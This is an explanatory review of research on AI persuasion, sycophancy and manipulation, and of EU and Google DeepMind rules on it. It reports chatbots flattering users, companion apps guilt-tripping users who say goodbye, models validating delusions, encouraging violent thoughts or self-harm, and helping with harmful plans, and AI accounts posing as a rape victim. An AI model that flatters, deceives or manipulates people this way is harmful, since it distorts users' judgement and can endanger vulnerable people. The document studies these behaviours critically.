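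Open persuasion can also change what people do. In the same study, people who talked to an AI about Save the Children gave away about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had talked about something unrelated. The canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Attitudes and behaviour don't always change together, so a change in survey answers doesn't reliably predict how many people will sign a petition.

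Campaign advertising is a more practical standard than champion debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in earlier elections. The typical shift on policy issues is much larger, at 10 points, perhaps because people have firmer views about famous candidates than about policy.

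### Persuading people of things that are false

AI's power to persuade is more worrying because it does not work mainly for true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale and lowered it by 12.1. The ordinary version promoted conspiracies just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points.

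When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief in the conspiracies by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them stayed about as effective. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from about 23% to 6%. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

The damage was also reversible. A second conversation correcting the ordinary model's false claims left people believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start. This is reassuring when someone catches the mistakes, but a person who has encountered a hidden argument wouldn't usually know there was anything to correct.

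In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, telling a model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive. The two results are compatible. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so a model restricted to the truth could offer little support for them. Ordinary policy disputes have true facts on both sides, so a model can make a one-sided case without inventing anything. An honesty rule would therefore do much less to limit a chatbot that secretly argues against a tariff, for example.

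### Why a few minutes of autocomplete did more

One session with a biased writing assistant shifted opinions by roughly 0.2 SD in 2023 and perhaps 0.4 SD in 2026. Most users didn't notice the bias, so hidden influence can apparently shift opinions as much as an open conversation. Several things could explain why eight weeks of hidden influence had so little effect here.

| Possible reason | What was different about autocomplete | Evidence so far |
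|---|---|---|
| Dose | Every user saw suggestions on the issue | Not tested separately |
| Attention | The task made people think about the issue | Not tested separately |
| Writing | People put the argument into their own essay | Partly tested |
| Timing | The survey came minutes later | Tested for open persuasion |
| Topic | The essays covered other issues | Makes immovable views unlikely |

The topic is the easiest explanation to rule out, because one open conversation moved people's views on economic policy a long way. It also doesn't seem to matter much that the hidden chatbot always argued against what people believed. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with the model moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4, partly because they had further to go.

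Timing probably explains some of the gap. In studies of open persuasion, about 40% of the effect remained after one month and 14% after five to ten months. These rates suggest that if the hidden arguments had worked as well as the open conversation but had all come in the first few days, between 0.05 and 0.15 SD would have remained at the end. The observed effect of 0.034 SD is below that range, though its margin of error overlaps with much of it. Some of the arguments presumably came later and had less time to fade, which makes timing a weaker explanation.

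Writing may have strengthened the autocomplete effect, since people who only read a list of the assistant's arguments shifted less than people who wrote with it. But Kalla's open conversation produced a large shift without asking anyone to write an essay, although participants still wrote their own replies.

The remaining possibilities are dose and attention, which are hard to separate. An autocomplete user spends several minutes seeing repeated suggestions about one subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about their mortgage might get one sentence about interest-rate policy and skip it to find the monthly payment. Researchers could separate the two by randomly varying whether a chatbot raises the policy once, five times or twenty times, then asking people what they remembered.

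However, hidden arguments could also have an advantage, because people may not resist persuasion they don't recognise. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on topics such as the best time of day to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. But if people don't argue even with a chatbot that openly disagrees with them, disguising the argument may gain very little.

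### Getting people to listen

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay participants to receive the message. Simon calls getting people's attention the difficult part, and cites an estimate from Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would not transform campaigning.

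Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects outside experiments and found almost none. The best evidence is from a campaign in the 2026 American midterms that used AI chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved 10 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points.

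His other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans lost heavily. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, when successful Republican persuasion should have produced an error in the other direction. But the failure of advertisements, even ones made with AI, is weak evidence about chatbots. Many things affect elections, and Republicans might have done slightly worse without the spending.

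Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This shows that plenty of fluent text doesn't produce an audience. Those operations used much older models, but a better model would have faced the same lack of an audience.

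The eight-week experiment shows a second obstacle. Kalla's participants already had a chatbot to talk to, so nobody had to knock on their doors or get them to answer a text. But the chatbot still had to wait for its subject to come up. A political message can fail to reach people even when they regularly talk to the chatbot meant to deliver it.

### When people bring the subject up themselves

The exposure argument is much weaker when users ask about the topic someone wants to influence. The hidden sales pitch in the book experiment easily reached participants because they had all come to choose a book. Voters may increasingly turn to chatbots in the same way. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that one in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race.

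Campaigns have begun to take an interest in what chatbots say about candidates. The firm Visigent proposed publishing hundreds of policy pages for a Republican candidate in Massachusetts and regularly checking what ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots said about him, though Reuters didn't establish that the campaign adopted the plan. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal-leaning candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads a team that built a system for this purpose. Neither report measured the effect on voters. The tactic would still avoid the problem of voters not answering campaign texts, since the voter starts the conversation and may not realise that a campaign helped to write the answer.

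*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. In different threads, they posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

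Linch considers this a better guide to real misuse than most experiments, because real manipulators would lie too. That seems right, but the forum is for people who have asked to be persuaded, so the setting is about as favourable to persuasion as any. The arguments were also made openly, with only their source hidden. Linch still thinks AI persuasion in the wider world is less effective than professional human persuasion, mostly because its visible effects are so small.

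A chatbot can shift users' political views even when nobody has told it to persuade them. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes. Some versions of the model were told to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, but none were told to persuade. A version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on an 11-point scale, compared with people who only recorded their own views. The version told to maintain "not far enough" moved them 0.96 points in that direction, and the version told to maintain "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way.

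The model's default behaviour shifted opinions about as much as an instruction to defend the less congenial side. The study had 616 participants, one topic and a model that has since been retired. After ten minutes on a sensitive subject, some participants may also have given the answer they thought more respectable. The researchers chose the subject, so this experiment didn't measure how often feminism comes up when people choose their own either. But it does show that a model can shift opinion without anyone telling it to, in which case there may be no secret instruction for an investigator to find.

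### One percentage point across many users

Suppose 100 million people use the same chatbot, they are evenly divided on a policy, and the company secretly steers them all towards supporting it. New supporters can only come from the 50 million opponents. If one in every 100 opponents changes sides, the policy gains 500,000 supporters and its support among users rises from 50% to 50.5%, which could change the result of a close referendum.

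A rival chatbot could cancel most of this effect. If 60 million of those people use the first chatbot and 40 million use another that steers just as hard in the opposite direction, the first adds 300,000 supporters and the second removes 200,000. The net gain is 100,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. If both had the same number of users, the effects would cancel out completely. A tilt shared by all the popular models could therefore matter more than a stronger tilt in one of them.

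The estimate already includes the effect of ordinary opposition and doesn't need to be reduced for it again, since Kalla's participants presumably kept reading the news and talking to their families during the eight weeks. The experiment did not include organised opposition, such as a newspaper that discovers the hidden instruction or a campaign that answers it.

Chatbots like Kalla's would have no such effect on the total. They argued against whatever each person believed, so on an evenly divided issue they would convert roughly as many supporters as opponents. A company with an agenda would have to push everyone the same way, and Frantzi and colleagues found that one direction was easier than the other.

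The 500,000 estimate is also very uncertain. Given the rough margin of error above, the true shift could be anywhere from zero to about 1.75 million people, three and a half times the estimate. No one knows what happens after eight weeks, either. The effect might grow with each year of use, or it might level off as old arguments fade and new ones replace them. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the things researchers still need to test.

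### A warning that helped

Warnings about bias had no detectable effect on people using autocomplete, but they worked much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a short notice saying that language models can have motives beyond providing accurate information, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

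The notice cut the shift in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). The absolute reduction was modest, at 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, which was about housing, and 3.2 points in the second, which covered 15 topics. The second result just missed statistical significance. Also telling some people in the second experiment exactly which position the model would argue for gave them no detectable extra protection.

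The model argued openly in these conversations, but people who didn't see the notice had no warning of its purpose. Concealing the purpose of an open argument seems to make it nearly twice as effective. This is a different kind of subtlety from hiding the argument inside eight weeks of other conversations, and on present evidence it is better at changing minds. But disclosure made little difference in the book experiment, possibly because people have less reason to resist a novel than a political opinion.

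The contrast with autocomplete may be partly due to sample size, since the autocomplete study could have missed the effect of a warning that removed only part of the shift. In a conversation, people who have been warned can also ask for the other side, which autocomplete doesn't allow.

Suspicion can make people reject good information too. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Those who heard that the model was politically biased were less persuaded to give up the belief. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't test whether the notice also made people resist accurate corrections.

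Their participants read the warning just before a single conversation. Someone using a secretly political chatbot would have to remember it weeks later, while asking about something unrelated, such as their mortgage. It would also be very hard to test whether the warning helped. If it halved an effect of 0.034 SD, an experiment would need more than 50,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably.

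## Flattery and emotional pressure from chatbots

Chatbots can flatter users in any conversation, whereas they can slip in a political argument only when its subject comes up. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it agree with users and praise them far more than before. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes uncritical praise for virtually any idea, even destructive ones. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

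Researchers call chatbot flattery sycophancy. Users can see the praise but may not notice that it steers them, because a compliment on a plan doesn't look like an argument for carrying it out.

### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to reinforcement learning, which trains the model to give the kinds of replies that score well on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

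Training can favour flattery even though nobody asked for it, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total score and quality for the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test. No published study seems to have examined how the update affected the people who used it during those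 few days.

### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models flatter people and how the flattery affects them. The researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. In an example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

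The study's most quoted figure is that AI endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49 seems to be the average gap, in percentage points, across three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47), so it doesn't mean that AI endorsed them one and a half times as often.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with those who had the critical chatbot, those who had the sycophantic one rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. Judging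 by the confidence intervals, these differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 SD. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were more likely to use it again. A warm, humanlike tone didn't change the effect on their judgement. Telling them that the advice came from an AI didn't either, although it made them trust the advice less.

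### Flattery compared with neutral advice

The effect on conviction is larger than the 0.36 SD that Kalla found for one open political conversation, but Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so flattery may account for only part of it. For example, if a neutral conversation would have left someone at 4 on the scale, flattery might have raised them to 4.2 and criticism lowered them to 3.2. Most of the one-point gap would then come from the criticism. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval.

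Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, built a neutral chatbot by having a model remove any validating language from its replies (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. So criticism may account for much of the difference in the earlier experiments. However, the two teams asked different questions, and someone can become less willing to apologise without blaming the other person more.

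If criticism does account for the effect, the main harm from a sycophantic adviser is that people miss advice that would have changed their minds. How much they lose then depends on whom they would have asked instead, so a user whose friends always take their side loses little.

It is also unclear how many of these changes were harmful. In the imagined quarrels, the consensus was that the participant should make amends, but nobody checked who was right in the real ones, and some people apologise too readily. The ratings recorded only what people said they would do, and no one followed up to see whether friendships suffered.

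Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems, such as whether to end a friendship, chosen because uncritical support could be harmful. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of seven, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also became relatively more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot instead of to friends and family, by 0.19 SD.

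The researchers found no effect on how much time people spent with others, on how well other people seemed to understand them, or on intellectual humility. They suggest that people were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did. That explanation is tentative because the feeling was an outcome of the experiment. The comparison with a neutral chatbot also doesn't show that people would have been more satisfied without a chatbot.

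These effects are small but clearer than the one Kalla found for hidden political persuasion, perhaps because all 12 conversations contained flattery.

Users may prefer sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A company that trains its models on such preferences will make them more sycophantic unless something else in the training counteracts it.

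### Keeping people from leaving

Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, have a commercial reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with each chatbot and then say it was leaving. They judged 31% of the replies manipulative, for example because they tried to make the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, while the wellness app Flourish produced no such replies. Without Flourish, the average was 37%.

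The researchers ran experiments to test whether such replies work. In one, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
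|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The subtlest reply, which appealed to curiosity, kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were not detectably more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. The openly needy and coercive replies kept people for less time and put many of them off. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, however, open persuasion sold more than concealed persuasion. Curiosity may work differently because it gives people nothing to argue with.

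De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times in engagement after people said goodbye. That figure can only refer to messages, because the largest increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 extra seconds. Much of the extra conversation was people trying to leave again. Among those who sent at least one more message, about 75% repeated that they were going and 43% were being polite. One person replied to a chatbot that had described grabbing their arm, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

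Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. These participants had known their companions for only 15 minutes, so guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

An extra 82 seconds is hardly a loss. If it happened once a day, it would add up to about eight hours a year, but users would probably learn that the "one more thing" is never very interesting. The experiments are good evidence that these tactics change behaviour against people's stated wishes, but they don't show that anyone ended up lonelier, poorer or more dependent.

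### Delusions and self-harm

The worst reported outcomes include suicide. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the cases of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, who died by suicide after using Character.AI and ChatGPT respectively. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI that included allegations of addiction, delusions and suicide. Lawsuits can reveal chat logs, but they contain allegations rather than findings, and people sue only when something has gone badly wrong.

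Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm and had a language model label the 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% presented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The chatbots usually acknowledged users' feelings about suicide, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 people died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

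These logs show that chatbots said such things to people in serious trouble, but not how unusual that is, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion and had no ordinary users for comparison. The same models may have flattered everyone just as much. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or said it loved the user. Such messages may have drawn people in, or people who were already absorbed may have both prompted them and kept talking.

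*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of cases. It analyses 185 reports of harm submitted to a support group, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found signs of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common delusional theme was that the AI was conscious. Four reports described a death by suicide. The clinicians worked from brief, unverified accounts. Pairs of clinicians agreed in only 71% of reports on whether delusions were present, and a colleague then settled the disagreements.

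Where people gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this was around the time of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats. But the update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain six months of cases by itself. The dates may also cluster in this period because the survey opened in August 2025 and people tend to report recent events.

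Case reports by doctors give more medical detail, and often more than one possible cause of the illness. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose illness they attribute to drugs. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after being diagnosed with psychosis. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep, and arrived at hospital with a fever.

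Collecting more cases wouldn't show whether chatbots caused the harm. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. If 2 in every 10,000 people developed psychosis each year regardless of chatbot use, that would include 180,000 of those users, and many would tell the chatbot about it. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent also don't show whether ChatGPT made those users worse. ChatGPT may help some of them. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms more than being on a waiting list did.

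But a chatbot can worsen an illness it didn't cause. The chatbot in Shah and Morrin's report seems to have supported the man's delusions and contradicted medical advice, which could delay recovery whatever started the episode. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that sycophancy and false statements by chatbots act on vulnerabilities people already have. This is plausible, but they call the mechanism provisional. Hospitals could test it by asking every new patient with psychosis about earlier chatbot use and comparing the answers with those of similar people who are well.

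### When the user only hints at danger

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so some test models on invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on eight pairs of conversations written by a clinician. In each conversation, a user becomes steadily more deluded and then plans something harmful. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in one version of each pair and disguises them as harmless requests in the other. Another model scored the replies.

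| Average score | Danger stated | Danger implied |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the delusion (0–2) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
| Helping with the harmful plan (0–2) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Turns on which the model suggested getting help (out of 6) | 2.89 | 1.55 |

"Implicit" here describes the user's words, not the models' replies, which were often blatant. In one conversation, a user who saw messages in repeating numbers hinted at a mission, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's reply called the mission "a sacred trust". The user then said they needed a higher perspective and asked about tall buildings, and the model recommended some. The results therefore show that models handle danger worse when users only imply it, much as filters miss hateful posts that contain no slurs. They don't compare subtle with explicit AI text.

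The models differed widely in how often they suggested getting help. Claude Sonnet 4 did so on an average of 4.6 of the six turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 0.7. All eight models are now old. The clinician had also written the user's lines in advance, so the user became more deluded whatever the model replied, and the test can't show whether a better answer would have calmed anyone. The test also didn't measure false alarms, so a model that treated every question about tall buildings as a sign of suicide would score well, even though it would upset many people who asked for ordinary reasons.

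### Monitoring the chatbot instead of the user

A company usually can't see whether a conversation harmed someone, because the damage may appear months later and depends on the person's life outside the chat. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, proposes monitoring eight chatbot behaviours instead. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it says it needs the user to stay, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

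Their best detector uses a lightweight filter to pick out suspicious replies and a language model to check them. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its flags were correct on average, and it found 76% of the cases. It mainly reads the chatbot's side of the conversation, so less of what users confide is exposed.

The detector flagged 14.9% of 6,237 chatbot replies in *DelusionEval* (2026), a test set built from real conversations of the kind that Moore and colleagues studied. The paper reports a rate of 1.5% in a sample of ordinary conversations. The true figure may be lower, because the detector should flag only what the language model also flags, and the language model's reported rate was 0.4%. The behaviours also clustered. A reply in which the chatbot said it needed the user was about seven times as likely as average after another such reply.

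These results show that the behaviours are common in conversations that went wrong, but don't establish that the behaviours caused the problems. The two sets of conversations involved different users and uses, and a user with delusions may prompt a chatbot to claim consciousness. Clustering is weak evidence of harm, since a chatbot playing a lover will keep playing one whether or not it harms the user. Akpinar and colleagues say that linking the behaviours to what happens to users will require separate longitudinal studies. They chose the eight behaviours partly because a detector can recognise them in a single reply.

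The list leaves out ordinary flattery, so the detector would probably have missed most of what was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. It would catch a companion chatbot that begs the user to stay, but probably not one that hints it has one more thing to say, a tactic that kept people talking more than twice as long.

A stronger test would give consenting users versions of a chatbot that differ in only one behaviour, such as claiming emotions, and track their sleep, relationships and beliefs over several months. Ibrahim and colleagues have already run a three-week experiment of this kind on sycophancy. Their evidence of an effect on ordinary users is better than what Akpinar and colleagues offer for any of their eight behaviours.

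## How laws and laboratory tests decide which subtle outputs matter

Akpinar and colleagues could list chatbot behaviours worth watching without proving that any of them hurts users. A law backed by fines needs a clearer threshold, and so does a laboratory deciding whether to release a model. The European Union bans manipulation that leads people into seriously harmful decisions. Google DeepMind tests how far a model could change people's minds, while text filters mainly check the wording.

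### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
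2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These substantially weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define the techniques, so the guidelines do. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. Manipulative ones typically exploit biases or weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed to add the other two. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbot text, since users can see every word.

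Despite the word "purposefully", the ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. According to the guidelines, a model can learn manipulative habits from its training data or from human ratings that reward them, and OpenAI partly attributed the flattering version of GPT-4o to users' ratings. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. Disclosure isn't a complete defence, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist. That seems sensible given the book and autocomplete experiments, in which labels and warnings made little detectable difference.

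For the third condition, a regulator would normally consider the effect on an average person in the affected group. The regulator only has to show that the technique was likely to change decisions, not that it changed anyone's. Minor influence doesn't count, and ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. Lawful persuasion, which the guidelines describe as open about its aims and respectful of people's judgement, doesn't count either.

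Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The guidelines consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also say that psychological harm may build up over time, but research on everyday slights has barely tested this claim.

### Three invented cases

Suppose the sponsored assistant from earlier persuades a shopper to pay £5 more for a kettle that is no better. A second assistant uses the same methods to sell a pensioner a fraudulent investment. A third gives a woman the correct date of an accountancy exam when she asks, but adds that she needn't worry about the sums because women like her excel at the people side of the job. She is annoyed, but takes the exam as planned.

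| Condition | Kettle | Investment | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banned technique | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Distorted decision | Probably | Yes | No |
| Significant harm from that decision | No | Yes | No |

The kettle assistant could meet the second condition even if everything it writes is true. The guidelines cite consumer cases in which the EU's highest court held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. But a loss of £5 isn't significant. Even a million shoppers losing £5 each probably wouldn't be enough, because under the guidelines the number of victims matters but the effect on each person should also be significant. The assistant might still break EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

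The ban covers neither the kettle assistant nor the remark, but for different reasons. If the kettle assistant sold something that could ruin the buyer, it would probably become illegal. The remark would stay outside the ban however much it hurt the woman, because the ban covers only harm that comes from a distorted decision, and her decision didn't change. If the remark had put her off the exam, the third condition might be met, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot had used a banned technique.

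The accountant's reference letter is harder to classify. It may influence an employer's decision, and the law counts harm to "another person", which would include the accountant. But a stereotype absorbed from training data may not be a manipulative or deceptive technique. The guidelines say that inadvertent bias shouldn't automatically fall under a related ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and they leave discrimination mainly to other EU laws.

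For companion apps, the fourth condition can decide whether the ban applies. The guidelines' examples of harmful manipulation include an app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Their examples of what falls outside the ban include a humanlike, engaging companion that is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or serious harm. The two apps might produce very similar text, so a regulator would need evidence about what happens to users to tell them apart. Existing experiments on companion apps don't provide that evidence.

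### How the ban stands in late 2026

The original Act had eight prohibitions. An amending law, the Omnibus, added two more from December 2026, and *Chapter II*, an online guide to this part of the Act, now lists all ten. National authorities enforce them, and anyone affected can complain. There seems to be no published decision applying the manipulation ban to a chatbot's text, so the examples in the guidelines are the best available indication of how it might work. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines aren't binding. The guidelines recommend a narrow reading because the fines are so high.

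### What Google DeepMind tests

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it checks for when it revised its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), keeps harmful manipulation on the list but calls it "exploratory" because the research is at an early stage. A model reaches the threshold for this capability if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

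That is a much higher bar than the EU's. The framework has a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm from biological and similar weapons, but not from manipulation, so a model that cost many people modest sums might never reach a threshold. The framework also covers manipulation only as misuse, where someone uses the model to cause harm, whereas the EU ban covers manipulation nobody intended. The framework recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a model that could be misused this way, on the grounds that the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

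The nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are the company's main published test of this capability on people. They covered finance and health as well as policy. In the investment task, people divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds and then chose whether to risk a small bonus on their strategy. In the health task, they compared two invented supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial. Gemini 3 Pro was most effective on finance and least effective on health.

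The health results complicate the finding that manipulative cues don't help. The version of the model told to use these cues reversed more people's preferences than the information cards or the version without the cues. The version without the cues was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences people already had. The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group, and participants found the model repetitive on health.

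In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. A model that seems safe in a British test may therefore have a different effect on Indian users.

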